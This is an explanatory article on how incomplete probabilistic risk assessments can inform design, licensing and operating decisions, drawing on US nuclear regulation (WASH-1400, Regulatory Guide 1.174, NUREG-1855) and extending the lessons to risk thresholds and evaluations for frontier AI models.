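# Using incomplete risk evaluations to inform design and deployment decisions

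## What a risk assessment contains and how it can be incomplete

A risk assessment is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system, how likely each failure is and how much harm it would cause. Designers use risk assessments to compare options, and regulators use them to decide whether to license a reactor, certify an aircraft or approve a medicine. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now also assess the risks of their models before releasing them. In all these fields, decision-makers usually work from an incomplete assessment, because some hazards were too hard to model, some tests have not yet been run, and nobody has thought of some of the dangers.

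A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a nuclear plant lists accident scenarios and estimates how often each would occur and how bad it would be. Its main result is the core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of accidents that damage the core, per reactor per year. A PRA can be incomplete. For example, it might model failures of pumps, valves and power supplies while the reactor runs at full power, but leave out fires, earthquakes and accidents during shutdown.

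Leaving hazards out of a risk assessment can more than halve the estimated risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, modelled an operating American site with two pressurised-water reactors. *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project, Volume 4* (Sancaktar, Ball and colleagues, 2023), a draft released for comment, put the core damage frequency (CDF) from internal events at 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, or about one accident in 15,000 years of running. (Internal events start inside the plant or in the electric grid it serves.) Fires, high winds and earthquakes brought the total to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The NRC's benchmark is 1 × 10⁻⁴, so including these hazards moves the estimate from below the benchmark to above it.

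| Source of core damage, one reactor | Plant as of 2012 | With later equipment |
|---|---|---|
| At power: internal events and floods | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| At power: fires | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| At power: high winds | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| At power: earthquakes | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| At power: total | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Shutdown: internal events | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
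| Shutdown: all other hazards | not calculated | not calculated |

The shutdown figures come from Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project, Volume 5*. The shutdown rates can't be added directly to the at-power rates, because shutdown rates are per calendar year and at-power rates are per year of actual running. The NRC calls this a full-scope study, but its staff never calculated the risk from fires or earthquakes during shutdown (last row).

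### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the definition that most later work starts from. A risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a line in a list, made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

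Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence. A one-in-a-million chance of 10,000 deaths and a one-in-a-hundred chance of one death have the same product, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that shows, for each level of harm, the probability of at least that much harm. To build it, an analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst.

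A CDF contains much less information than such a curve because it covers what can happen and how often for only one bad outcome, and mostly leaves out how bad that outcome would be for people outside the plant. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* sorts nuclear PRAs into three levels. Level 1 stops at core damage, Level 2 estimates how much radioactive material escapes and how fast, and Level 3 estimates health effects and economic loss. The uncertainty grows at each level. At the plant in the table, only about 1 percent of core damage accidents lead to a large early release, so what happens between core damage and harm to people matters a good deal. However, Level 3 studies are rare, and for decisions about particular plants, NRC staff compare Level 1 and limited Level 2 results with numerical objectives set for those levels.

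### How an event tree produces a frequency

Analysts use event trees to turn a list of scenarios into a numerical risk estimate. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and branches each time a safety system or an operator has to act, until every path ends in safety or in core damage. *Event Tree Analysis* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a teaching example small enough to work through by hand.

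A small crack lets coolant leak from the reactor vessel, with a frequency of 5.0 × 10⁻⁴, which can be read as a yearly rate. A high-pressure system should then pump in water, and it fails with probability 2.0 × 10⁻³. If it does, an operator has to open a relief valve so that a low-pressure system can take over. The operator fails to do so with probability 5.0 × 10⁻³, and the low-pressure system fails with probability 5.0 × 10⁻⁴. The frequency of each path is the product of the numbers along it:

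| Path to core damage | Calculation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure system fails, valve stays shut | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ × 2.0 × 10⁻³ × 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| High-pressure system fails, valve opens, low-pressure system fails | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ × 2.0 × 10⁻³ × 0.995 × 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Both paths | | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

A full PRA repeats this for every initiating event and adds up all the paths that end in core damage. The branch probabilities come largely from fault trees, diagrams that trace a system's failure back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. The operator's figure comes from a separate analysis of human error.

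The sum above counts every success of the high-pressure system as a safe ending. In Ahmed's description, a safe ending also requires the low-pressure system, which removes heat over the longer term. If the low-pressure system fails there too and nothing else can take its place, the extra path has a frequency of 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.998 × 5.0 × 10⁻⁴, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is some 45 times the total of the other two. In a real plant, such an accident would develop more slowly and leave time for repairs, so the true contribution would be smaller. Still, a single missing branch can add more to the total than all the included branches combined, and checking those branches more carefully would not reveal it.

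The multiplication is also correct only if each probability takes into account everything that has already happened on that path. A pump that fails once in 500 demands on an ordinary day may fail far more often after an earthquake, which may also have cracked the pipe and cut the power. Sancaktar and colleagues report very high failure probabilities for many components in their earthquake and fire models. An analyst therefore cannot account for those hazards by adding a small allowance to the ordinary failure rates.

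### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Even if analysts knew that a pump fails on average once in 500 demands, they could not predict which demand it will fail on. This randomness is called aleatory uncertainty, and studying the pump for longer does not reduce it. If they do not know whether the rate is one in 500 or one in 100, that lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data would help reduce it. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for what repeated trials would show and "probability" for how confident somebody is. A careful result therefore gives a probability distribution over possible frequencies, for instance 90 percent confidence that core damage happens less often than some stated rate.

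The structure of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) represents randomness. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge needs separate treatment. The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) divides it into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers that go into the tree. Serious failures are rare, so there is little data on them, and maintenance records do not always show whether a fault would have stopped a pump from working. Analysts give each input a range of values, use a computer to draw from those ranges many thousands of times, and look at the spread of the results. For the shutdown model with later equipment, Wood and colleagues found that the 95th percentile was 11.6 times the 5th.

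If two identical pumps share one uncertain failure rate, the analyst must draw the same value for both, or the estimated chance that both fail will be too low. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.009, its average is 0.005. Drawing a separate value for each pump is equivalent to squaring that average, which gives a 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ chance that both pumps fail independently. The correct figure is the average of the two squared rates, 4.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is roughly two-thirds higher.

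Model uncertainty arises when experts have several ways to represent something and do not agree on which is right. Drouin and colleagues give the example of the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps, whose behavior after a loss of cooling is unclear. The disagreement may also change the structure of the tree, as when nobody is sure whether one pump or two will keep the core covered. Analysts usually pick one assumption and then check how much the result changes under another. Wood and colleagues did this for the portable backup equipment that American plants keep for long power failures. They judged that its use would fail 30 percent of the time, and on that assumption (with a similar one for a steam-driven pump) the shutdown CDF fell by 49 percent. The reduction was 37 percent with failure probabilities of 50 percent, and 66 percent with perfect reliability. This could also be called parameter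 uncertainty, and Drouin and colleagues concede that the line between the two is not sharp.

Completeness uncertainty is the uncertainty about total risk that results from a model's omissions. Ranges and sensitivity checks do not capture it, because they only vary what is already in the model. The spread of 11.6 above, for example, does not account for fires during shutdown.

### Known gaps, unknown gaps and fidelity

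A known gap is a hazard, operating state or test that the assessors know they have left out. Drouin and colleagues describe several reasons for such gaps. There may be no accepted method for modelling the item, as with the effects of ageing or organisational behaviour at a plant. The work may cost more than the owner can spend. The analysts may also believe that the item's contribution is negligible, which can be correct but is itself a claim about risk. In each case, assessors can record the gap and then either extend the model to cover it or do a bounding analysis, which estimates the most risk the missing item could credibly add.

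Neither remedy is available for an unknown gap, a source of risk that nobody has identified. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have said no, which was a reasonable answer given what he knew. They also discuss a critic of reactor risk studies who worried less about the listed scenarios than about those the analysts had not thought of. They agree with the critic and propose adding a category for everything unlisted, though quantifying that category is itself a hard problem.

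An assessment can also be wrong even if its list of hazards is complete. Fidelity is how closely the assessed model, design or test matches the real system and its conditions of use. The 2012 column in the table describes the plant before its owner fitted new pump seals and acquired portable backup equipment. Including those changes in the model lowers the at-power total by 38 percent. The older model therefore overstates the plant's current risk, but an old model of a plant whose equipment has since worn out would understate it. Drouin and colleagues count the match between model and plant as part of epistemic uncertainty. Fidelity deserves a separate name because it needs a different remedy. Adding an earthquake study to a model that doesn't match the plant would not correct the mismatch.

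### What an AI developer's assessment contains

Before releasing a large model, a developer typically runs capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems or helping somebody make a biological weapon. The results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's best performance. The developer also tests its safeguards, the measures that limit what the model does, who can use it or who can steal it. One common method is red teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would. Somebody then judges the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Most large developers compare that judgement with their safety framework, a published policy that ties evaluation results to safeguards and release decisions.

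Little of this corresponds to a CDF. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) found that published risk estimates for AI largely measure capabilities. It argues that a capability score is an input to a risk model, whereas a decision needs an output in units of harm and likelihood. In an event tree for misuse, someone would have to attempt an attack, get access to the model, defeat the safeguards, receive help that makes a real difference, and carry out the attack against a particular target. Capability evaluations bear on whether the help would be useful, and safeguard tests bear on whether the attacker would get it. The developer's tests don't estimate how many people would try or how often they would succeed.

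*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons why the nuclear method does not carry over directly. AI models have little failure history. An engineer can divide a power system into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates and combine those rates, but a neural network has no such parts. Its behaviour also changes with further training and new releases, and it may fail in ways that nobody anticipated.

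Kaplan and Garrick would have disagreed that this rules out numerical estimates. They see probability as the tool for people without enough data, because it records how confident they are. Nuclear analysts also rely on judgement, though for fewer branches. An expert chose the 30 percent figure for portable equipment, for example. Wisakanto and colleagues accept part of this argument and propose estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, each about an order of magnitude wide. The bands avoid false precision, but the uncertainty compounds when estimates are multiplied. If three steps in a row are each known only to within a factor of ten, their product is uncertain by a factor of up to a thousand.

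### Three decisions an assessment may serve

People put these results to different uses, and the same gap can matter in one and hardly at all in another.

Engineers choosing a design compare options. They want to know whether a second pump or a different valve lowers the risk, and by how much for the money. The system may exist only on paper at this stage, and changing it is cheap. Kaplan and Garrick thought that all decisions about risk should be made by comparing options, because they held that a risk is acceptable only as part of the best available mix of cost, benefit and risk.

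Some decisions are about whether to allow, refuse or send back a single proposed step. Releasing an AI model is one such decision, and so is the earlier choice to let the developer's own staff use it. In nuclear regulation, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules require an applicant for a standard design approval or a manufacturing licence to describe a design-specific probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) and its results. The assessment need not be equally complete at every step. For the BWRX-300, a small reactor under review in Britain, GE Vernova states that the scope and detail of its assessment match the stage of the design and the second step of the British review.

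Once a system is running, the decision is whether to let it continue, and on what terms. Operators now have experience with the system, and stopping it has drawbacks that it did not have before. Often a pump has failed, or the owner wants to keep a backup generator out of service for longer, and someone must work out how much that change adds to the risk. NRC staff use models of individual plants to judge how serious such a failure is and how closely to inspect the plant afterwards. An AI developer faces a similar question when a model already in use gains access to new tools.

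## What an incomplete assessment can and cannot decide

An incomplete risk assessment can often show which of two options is safer, but much less often that either is safe enough. American nuclear regulators came to this distinction through a 1970s dispute over the first large probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear reactors, and their rules still reflect it.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

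In October 1975 the NRC released the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). A team led by Norman Rasmussen had used event trees and fault trees to estimate how often reactor cores would melt and what harm would follow. According to the press release, nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Somebody living near a plant supposedly had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing told Rasmussen that regulatory staff thought parts of the consequence calculation were optimistic but were in "substantial agreement" that the risk was very low.

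Both figures in the press release were claims about total risk, so they depended on everything the study had left out. After Congressman Morris Udall raised doubts, the NRC asked seven scientists under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. They included past critics and defenders of the study.

*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) found the Rasmussen team's method sound but its claimed precision unjustified. The team had given its final probability an uncertainty of a factor of five, which the reviewers thought was too small, though they could not work out a better figure. Data on many failures were thin, the statistics contained errors, and the team had not properly counted single causes that disable several components at once. The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and extended the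 results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump trip, missing from many of the 98, that cut the calculated chance of a core melt tenfold in accidents where the reactor fails to shut down.

The reviewers could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. Any accidents left out of the study would make it too low, but the team had also given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which would make it too high. Lewis repeated this on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and added that he thought Rasmussen agreed the study had understated its uncertainty.

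Lewis and colleagues held that no set of event trees can include every accident. They judged completeness by whether analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that the accidents they left out add little to the risk. The group disagreed about whether Rasmussen's team had shown this. Some members were reassured that several hundred reactor-years of operation had revealed no clear sign of a major accident type missing from the study. Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could be so confident about a system as complex as a nuclear plant. The group as a whole did not accept that fires and earthquakes added only negligible risk, and later work supports its view on fires. In the NRC model that Sancaktar and colleagues described, fires contribute almost as much core damage as all internal events and floods.

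In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review, withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, and declared the estimate of overall risk unreliable. Staff could no longer use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision, but could still use them to compare alternative designs or requirements if they took the criticisms into account. The commissioners also supported wider use of PRA where the data were good enough. A few days later Gilinsky (1979), in *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*, urged his fellow commissioners to explain publicly the NRC's basis for licensing reactors. He expected the explanation to rest mostly on the safety record and the NRC's reviews of design and construction.

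In March 1979, two months after the NRC withdrew its support for the total, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed the value of the study's rankings. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks, operating disturbances and human error as important sources of risk, and a combination of these caused the accident. Lewis and colleagues had already complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect the importance of these risks. *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum, 2000) quotes Robert Bernero, an NRC official, who said in 1983 that the nuclear community had concentrated on using PRA to test safety goals and neglected practical uses that "had anticipated a TMI-type event".

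### When a comparison survives a gap

Suppose engineers are choosing between designs A and B, and their model leaves out earthquakes. It gives CDFs of 2 and 5 accidents per million years. The choice depends on what earthquakes would add to each design:

| Accidents per million years | Design A | Design B | Safer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled risk only | 2 | 5 | A |
| Earthquakes add 10 to both | 12 | 15 | A |
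| Earthquakes add 20 to A and 10 to B | 22 | 15 | B |

If earthquakes add 10 accidents per million years to both designs, A is still safer by 3. But A's risk is then 12, six times the estimate of 2 that left earthquakes out, and B is only 1.25 times as risky as A instead of 2.5 times.

If earthquakes add 20 to A and 10 to B, B is the better choice. This could happen if A had all its pumps in one building, where operators could reach them quickly but a single collapse would destroy them all. Housing the pumps together would then lower A's modelled risk but raise its earthquake risk, which the model leaves out.

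Write *m* for a design's modelled risk and *g* for the risk in the gap. A is safer than B if

g(A) − g(B) < m(B) − m(A)

The right-hand side is 3, so the engineers need to know only how much the earthquake risk differs between the designs, not how large it is. Analysts can leave a hazard out of a comparison if it adds the same risk to every option. If the risk differs, they have to show that the difference is smaller than the modelled advantage, which requires at least a rough study of the omitted hazard.

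When two estimated risks differ greatly, an assessment can omit more without getting their order wrong. *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes a fairly typical American pressurised-water reactor at which loss of grid power accounts for 39 percent of the core damage frequency and loss of instrument air for 2 percent. Omitted accidents would reverse that order only if they added far more to the risk from losing instrument air than to the risk from losing grid power. NRC inspectors therefore have good reason to spend much more time on the emergency diesel generators, which supply power when the grid fails, than on the air system.

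Overestimating the risk of only one design can also distort a comparison. Suppose fires add 1 to the risk of each design. Analysts model B's fires in detail and get 1, but use a crude upper estimate of 8 for A. A then appears to have a risk of 10, when its true risk is 3, and B a risk of 6. The ranking is wrong even though neither total understates the risk. Drouin and colleagues warn of this problem when plant owners rank equipment by its importance to safety. Fire models may leave out systems that could help, because tracing all the cables takes too much work, so fires may look more important than they are.

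### Designing a reactor with an unfinished PRA

GE Hitachi, GE Vernova's nuclear business, used an incomplete PRA to find weak points in the BWRX-300 and choose between design options as the design developed. *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 15.6* (2025), part of the company's submission to Britain's staged design review, covers internal events in all operating modes, but covers fires, floods, earthquakes, high winds and dropped loads only at full power. The earthquake and wind models come from North American sites because the company had not yet ranked external hazards for a British one. The PRA does not include a Level 3 analysis of harm to the public.

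British regulators also expect a designer to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In effect, the designer must add every further precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. GE Hitachi acknowledged that it could not yet make a full ALARP assessment because the PRA was unfinished.

An ALARP case consists largely of comparisons, but gaps in the model can still distort them, because many precautions act on exactly the hazards that the model leaves out. For example, a fire barrier that matters only during shutdown has no calculated benefit in a model without shutdown fires, so it would look like a waste of money. The partial PRA can therefore support adding a precaution whose modelled benefit already justifies the cost, but not rejecting one whose benefit may lie outside the model.

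GE Hitachi also expected the finished PRA to show very low risk compared with traditional targets. The company's goal for the CDF is 10⁻⁶ per year, a hundred times lower than the NRC's benchmark of 10⁻⁴. If the modelled risk meets that goal, omitted hazards would have to add nearly a hundred times the modelled risk to reach the benchmark. A much smaller omission could still push the total above the company's goal.

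### Regulatory Guide 1.174

In a 1995 policy statement quoted by Drouin and colleagues, the NRC extended PRA to all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allowed. Staff were to use it to complement the existing "deterministic" approach, which requires a plant to withstand a list of specified accidents with set margins, whatever their calculated probability. The statement also kept defence in depth, the practice of placing several independent barriers between a failure and the public.

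In this approach, which the NRC calls "risk-informed", decision-makers weigh the calculated risk together with the deterministic rules. A "risk-based" decision would rest on the calculated risk alone. The deterministic rules may protect the public against an accident that the PRA has missed. For example, a containment building can hold back radioactive material even if nobody predicted what damaged the core.

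The central guide for existing plants is the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*, or Regulatory Guide 1.174, whose third revision the NRC issued in January 2018. An owner who wants to change the terms on which a plant holds its licence should meet five principles:

1. The change complies with current regulations, unless the owner is openly asking for an exemption.
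2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The owner monitors the effects of the change.

Only the fourth principle depends directly on the PRA's numbers. For CDF, the NRC uses these acceptance guidelines, with values ten times lower for large early releases of radioactive material:

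| Calculated increase in CDF, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Considers it without a calculated total CDF, unless there are signs that the total is well above 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers it only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Does not normally consider it |

The plant that Sancaktar and colleagues modelled shows how omitting hazards from an assessment could change a decision. If its owner had proposed a change in 2012 that added 3 × 10⁻⁶ to the CDF, the request would have qualified under a PRA that covered only internal events and floods. It would not have qualified with fires, winds and earthquakes included, because the total CDF then exceeded 10⁻⁴. Even with the later equipment, the at-power total is barely under that limit.

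A change that adds less than 10⁻⁶ usually avoids this problem because the owner need not establish the total. But calculating the increase means comparing the plant before and after the change, and a gap can distort that comparison. If the owner wants to test a pump less often and the pump matters mostly in fires, a model without fires will understate the increase. Drouin and colleagues suggest narrowing the request. An owner without a fire model could leave alone all equipment that limits fire risk. The fire risk, whatever it is, then stays the same, so g is equal before and after the change and the comparison holds.

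### Four regimes of scrutiny

NRC staff demand more justification when a result is closer to the guideline. Drouin and colleagues divide requests into four regimes. In Regime 1, the mean result is about a tenth of the guideline or less. A qualitative argument about uncertainty is generally enough, and staff would not normally audit the PRA. In Regime 2, the result is within a factor of ten of the guideline but not close enough to challenge it. Staff look more closely at the problems peer reviewers found in the PRA and how the owner fixed them.

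In Regime 3 the result is slightly above or below the guideline. Staff expect compensatory measures (added precautions that offset a weakness) and would probably audit the main contributors and assumptions. In Regime 4 the result clearly exceeds the guideline, and staff typically refuse the change unless it lowers the plant's overall risk. With the limit of 10⁻⁵ on added CDF, an increase of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would fall in Regime 1, 4 × 10⁻⁶ in Regime 2, 9 × 10⁻⁶ in Regime 3 and 3 × 10⁻⁵ in Regime 4.

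A wide margin also protects against omissions. If a result is a tenth of its guideline, the omitted risk could be nine times as large as the modelled risk before the total reached the guideline. At the plant in Sancaktar and colleagues' study, fires, winds and earthquakes together added a risk about 1.3 times as large as that from internal events and floods. A tenfold margin would have easily covered that omission, but a result just under the guideline would have exceeded it once those hazards were included.

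However, the regimes are partly circular, because a PRA that omits a large hazard gives a lower result and may therefore attract less scrutiny. NRC staff guard against this by checking separately whether the PRA covers the hazards and operating states that matter to the request. If the owner has left some out without good reason, staff will probably reject the request as a risk-informed application. This check works for known gaps but can't find a hazard that neither the owner nor the staff have thought of. The margin and the deterministic rules are the only protection against such hazards.

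### The dispute over tests and inspections

Critics argued that the NRC was applying these ideas to PRAs that were not good enough. In 2000, Lochbaum, then a safety engineer at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that the NRC was letting plant owners cut back tests and inspections based on incomplete and inaccurate PRAs. He wanted the NRC to stop until the faults were corrected.

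Part of his evidence was that assessments of similar plants gave very different results. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri share a standard design, yet in their assessments some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to lead to core damage at Callaway. Watts Bar in Tennessee at first appeared 13 times as likely to have an accident as its sister plant Sequoyah, but only twice as likely after recalculation. Much of the difference evidently came from the analysts. This is a serious problem for absolute claims and comparisons between plants, but less serious for a before-and-after comparison in which one team uses the same model twice.

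His complaint about assumptions is harder to answer. The PRAs assumed that ageing did no damage and that plants had no design faults, although owners reported hundreds of design, construction and installation problems a year. Inspections exist partly to find worn parts and hidden faults. A model that assumes there are none will underestimate how much inspections reduce risk, and cutting them will seem to add almost no risk. The model therefore can't reliably compare more frequent inspections with less frequent ones, because it omits the problems that the extra inspections would find.

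One argument for the NRC's practice is that even an imperfect PRA could add something to the old rules. Kee and Johnson (2016) point out in *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications* that engineers had set test intervals and permitted repair times mainly by judgement, without a quantitative risk analysis. Testing also takes safety equipment out of service, so more testing is not always safer. Kee and Johnson found the NRC much more reluctant to rely on calculated risk in plant design, where engineers already had established standards and physical tests. There, it mainly wanted PRAs to reveal accidents that designers had overlooked.

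A fixed cap on repair time can limit the effect of errors in a risk calculation. Under a scheme in use at one two-reactor site since 2007, the owner calculates how long a plant may run with equipment out of service before the accumulated chance of core damage reaches a set limit. If that limit were 10⁻⁵ and the core damage frequency (CDF) during the repair were 10⁻⁴ per year, the calculation would allow a tenth of a year, or 36 days. The scheme caps the time at 30 days regardless. This protection is only partial, because if omitted hazards doubled the CDF during the repair, the correct answer would be 18 days and the cap would still be too long.

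The NRC's later guidance addresses Lochbaum's point about assumptions more directly. Drouin and colleagues consider what happens when an owner relaxes the special quality and testing requirements for some equipment. No accepted model predicts how much less reliable the equipment will become, so the owner assumes that its failure rate rises by some factor, shows that the plant's risk would increase only slightly even then, and afterwards monitors whether the real failure rate stays within that factor. This accounts for the missing effect in the comparison, provided the factor is large enough and failures are frequent enough to measure.

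The NRC has continued to expand the use of risk information. An NRC guide in effect since June 2026 accepts an industry method as an alternative to the usual criteria for judging changes to a facility described in its safety report, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*.

### Risk thresholds for AI

AI developers and regulators also have to decide how much weight to give a calculated risk. Touzet and colleagues sketch an arrangement where developers model a system's risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with preset limits before certifying a release. These limits would work like the NRC's guideline for CDF, but would rest on estimates backed by much less data.

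In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung would give risk estimates a less direct role. A risk threshold defines how much risk is too much. For example, a company might require that a model not raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold defines which abilities would make a model too dangerous. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung regard risk thresholds as more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. If risk estimates improve, risk thresholds could inform decisions more directly.

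This keeps a release decision from depending on an unreliable number, but a gap in the risk model can still distort earlier decisions. If the risk model omits a route to harm, the company may set the related capability threshold too high or never test for the capability.

Wisakanto and colleagues' "PRA for AI" framework is meant to make such omissions less likely. Assessors go systematically through a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and the tools and access it has. They trace how each could lead to harm in society and record their reasons for the likelihood and severity bands they choose. A workbook combines the results into a report card. Decision-makers consider it alongside other evidence and acceptance criteria, which makes this a risk-informed use of the estimates in the NRC's sense.

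Such broad bands can settle only clear cases. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of some disaster. An estimate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 reaches the limit, like a result in the NRC's Regime 3. An estimate between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 leaves at least a tenfold margin, as in Regime 1. That margin would have to cover poor judgement about the listed routes to harm and every route the assessors missed.

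Nuclear regulators can accept some of this uncertainty because the deterministic rules also apply. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including aviation and finance, combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic requirements. They argue that AI should do the same, but that strong guarantees about how current models will behave are hard to give because the models are opaque. An incomplete AI assessment is therefore backed by weaker guarantees than an equally incomplete PRA of a reactor.

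Comparing a new model with one already in use, to avoid absolute claims, is open to the same error as comparing designs A and B. If nobody has tested either model with outside software tools, and the new model is much better at using them, the tests have left out the part of the risk where the models differ most.

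## Screening and bounding the gaps that are known

A plant owner who knows what a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) leaves out can add the missing part, change the proposal so that the missing part doesn't matter, or show that it is too small to affect the decision. NUREG-1855, by Drouin and colleagues, gives American owners a procedure for choosing among these options and carrying them out, but the procedure works only for known gaps.

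### What the decision needs

The owner first lists everything the proposed change would affect, including equipment with no formal safety role, and uses the list to work out which hazards and operating states the PRA has to cover. Suppose the owner wants to replace a component designed to survive earthquakes with an ordinary one. If the new component is just as reliable in all other circumstances, only the earthquake risk changes, so the lack of a fire model doesn't matter. If the new component is also more likely to fail without an earthquake, the owner needs the rest of the PRA too.

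The owner then checks what the PRA covers. Drouin and colleagues provide a checklist of more than 40 hazards, including fires, earthquakes, mussels that block a water intake, and solar storms that disrupt the grid. They warn that the list may be incomplete and that analysts have to survey the plant and its surroundings themselves.

A PRA can cover the right hazards and still lack detail. Most PRAs leave out pipe failures, for instance, which matters if an owner wants to inspect some pipes less often. The owner could add the pipes to the model or judge each length of pipe by the importance of the modelled components on it.

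Drawing on experience in the Swedish nuclear industry, Sparre and Authén (2019) write in *Challenges in Risk Informed Decision Making* that PRA users had often ignored model and completeness uncertainty, largely for lack of time, money or routines. Analysts noted their simplifications in different parts of a plant's documentation without ranking them, so nobody could be sure which ones mattered most. The Forsmark plant now keeps them in one database, which records whether each one leads the PRA to overestimate or underestimate the risk, and by roughly how much. Analysts review the database for each new use of the PRA, because an omission that hardly changes the estimate of the plant's total risk may matter a great deal to one decision.

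### Completing the assessment or narrowing the decision

Extending the PRA is the most thorough remedy and usually the most expensive. Adding a whole hazard, such as fire, generally takes more work than adding detail to one the PRA already covers. Owners can't always avoid extending it. If a hazard is significant to the decision and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has endorsed a standard for modelling it, the NRC expects a model that meets the standard.

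The owner can instead narrow the decision. If the PRA doesn't cover shutdown, the owner could exclude from the change all equipment that limits risk during shutdown. This gives up some of the original proposal's benefit, and the owner has to repeat the first step because the narrower change affects different equipment.

Narrowing the decision still requires some knowledge of the missing hazard. To leave fire risk unchanged, for example, an owner has to know which equipment matters in a fire. A pump may be far from any likely fire, but its power cable may run through a room full of electrical cabinets. Tracing cables is a large part of building a fire model. An owner who hasn't traced them can exclude any equipment they are unsure about, but may then have little left to change.

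### Screening by argument

An owner who neither extends the PRA nor narrows the decision has to show that the gap is unimportant. Analysts call this screening, and they usually try it without numbers first. For example, they can screen out avalanches for a plant in the middle of a desert without calculating a frequency, because an avalanche cannot hit it.

Drouin and colleagues accept several arguments of this kind. An analyst may leave out a hazard that would neither shut the reactor down nor damage equipment needed in an accident, one that cannot occur close enough to affect the plant, or one that another part of the PRA already covers. However, each argument has to hold separately for full power, low power and shutdown, because a hazard that is harmless while the reactor runs may be dangerous when workers have taken some of the cooling equipment apart. Analysts also have to walk through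 an existing plant to confirm that its layout matches their assumptions.

According to Drouin and colleagues, a plant can meet the NRC's design requirements for a hazard and still have a calculated risk too high to ignore, so meeting those requirements doesn't show that the hazard is negligible. When operators would have a chance to stop an accident, analysts must estimate how often the operators would fail instead of dismissing the accident.

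### Three grades of calculation

If argument alone isn't enough, the analyst estimates the missing risk. Drouin and colleagues describe three grades of estimate, from most to least pessimistic.

A bounding analysis combines the highest credible frequency with the worst credible outcome. An outcome is credible if relevant experts could believe it and it has a sound technical basis. To bound the risk from fires in one room, an analyst would count every fire and assume that each one destroys all the equipment there, that sprinklers don't reduce the damage, and that operators always fail at any action they need to take.

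A conservative analysis gives a higher risk than a best estimate would, but not necessarily the highest credible risk. For example, the analyst might assume that operators fail more often than expected, but not every time. The analyst may be pessimistic about only the frequency or only the outcome, provided that the other estimate is realistic, because too much optimism there could cancel out the pessimism.

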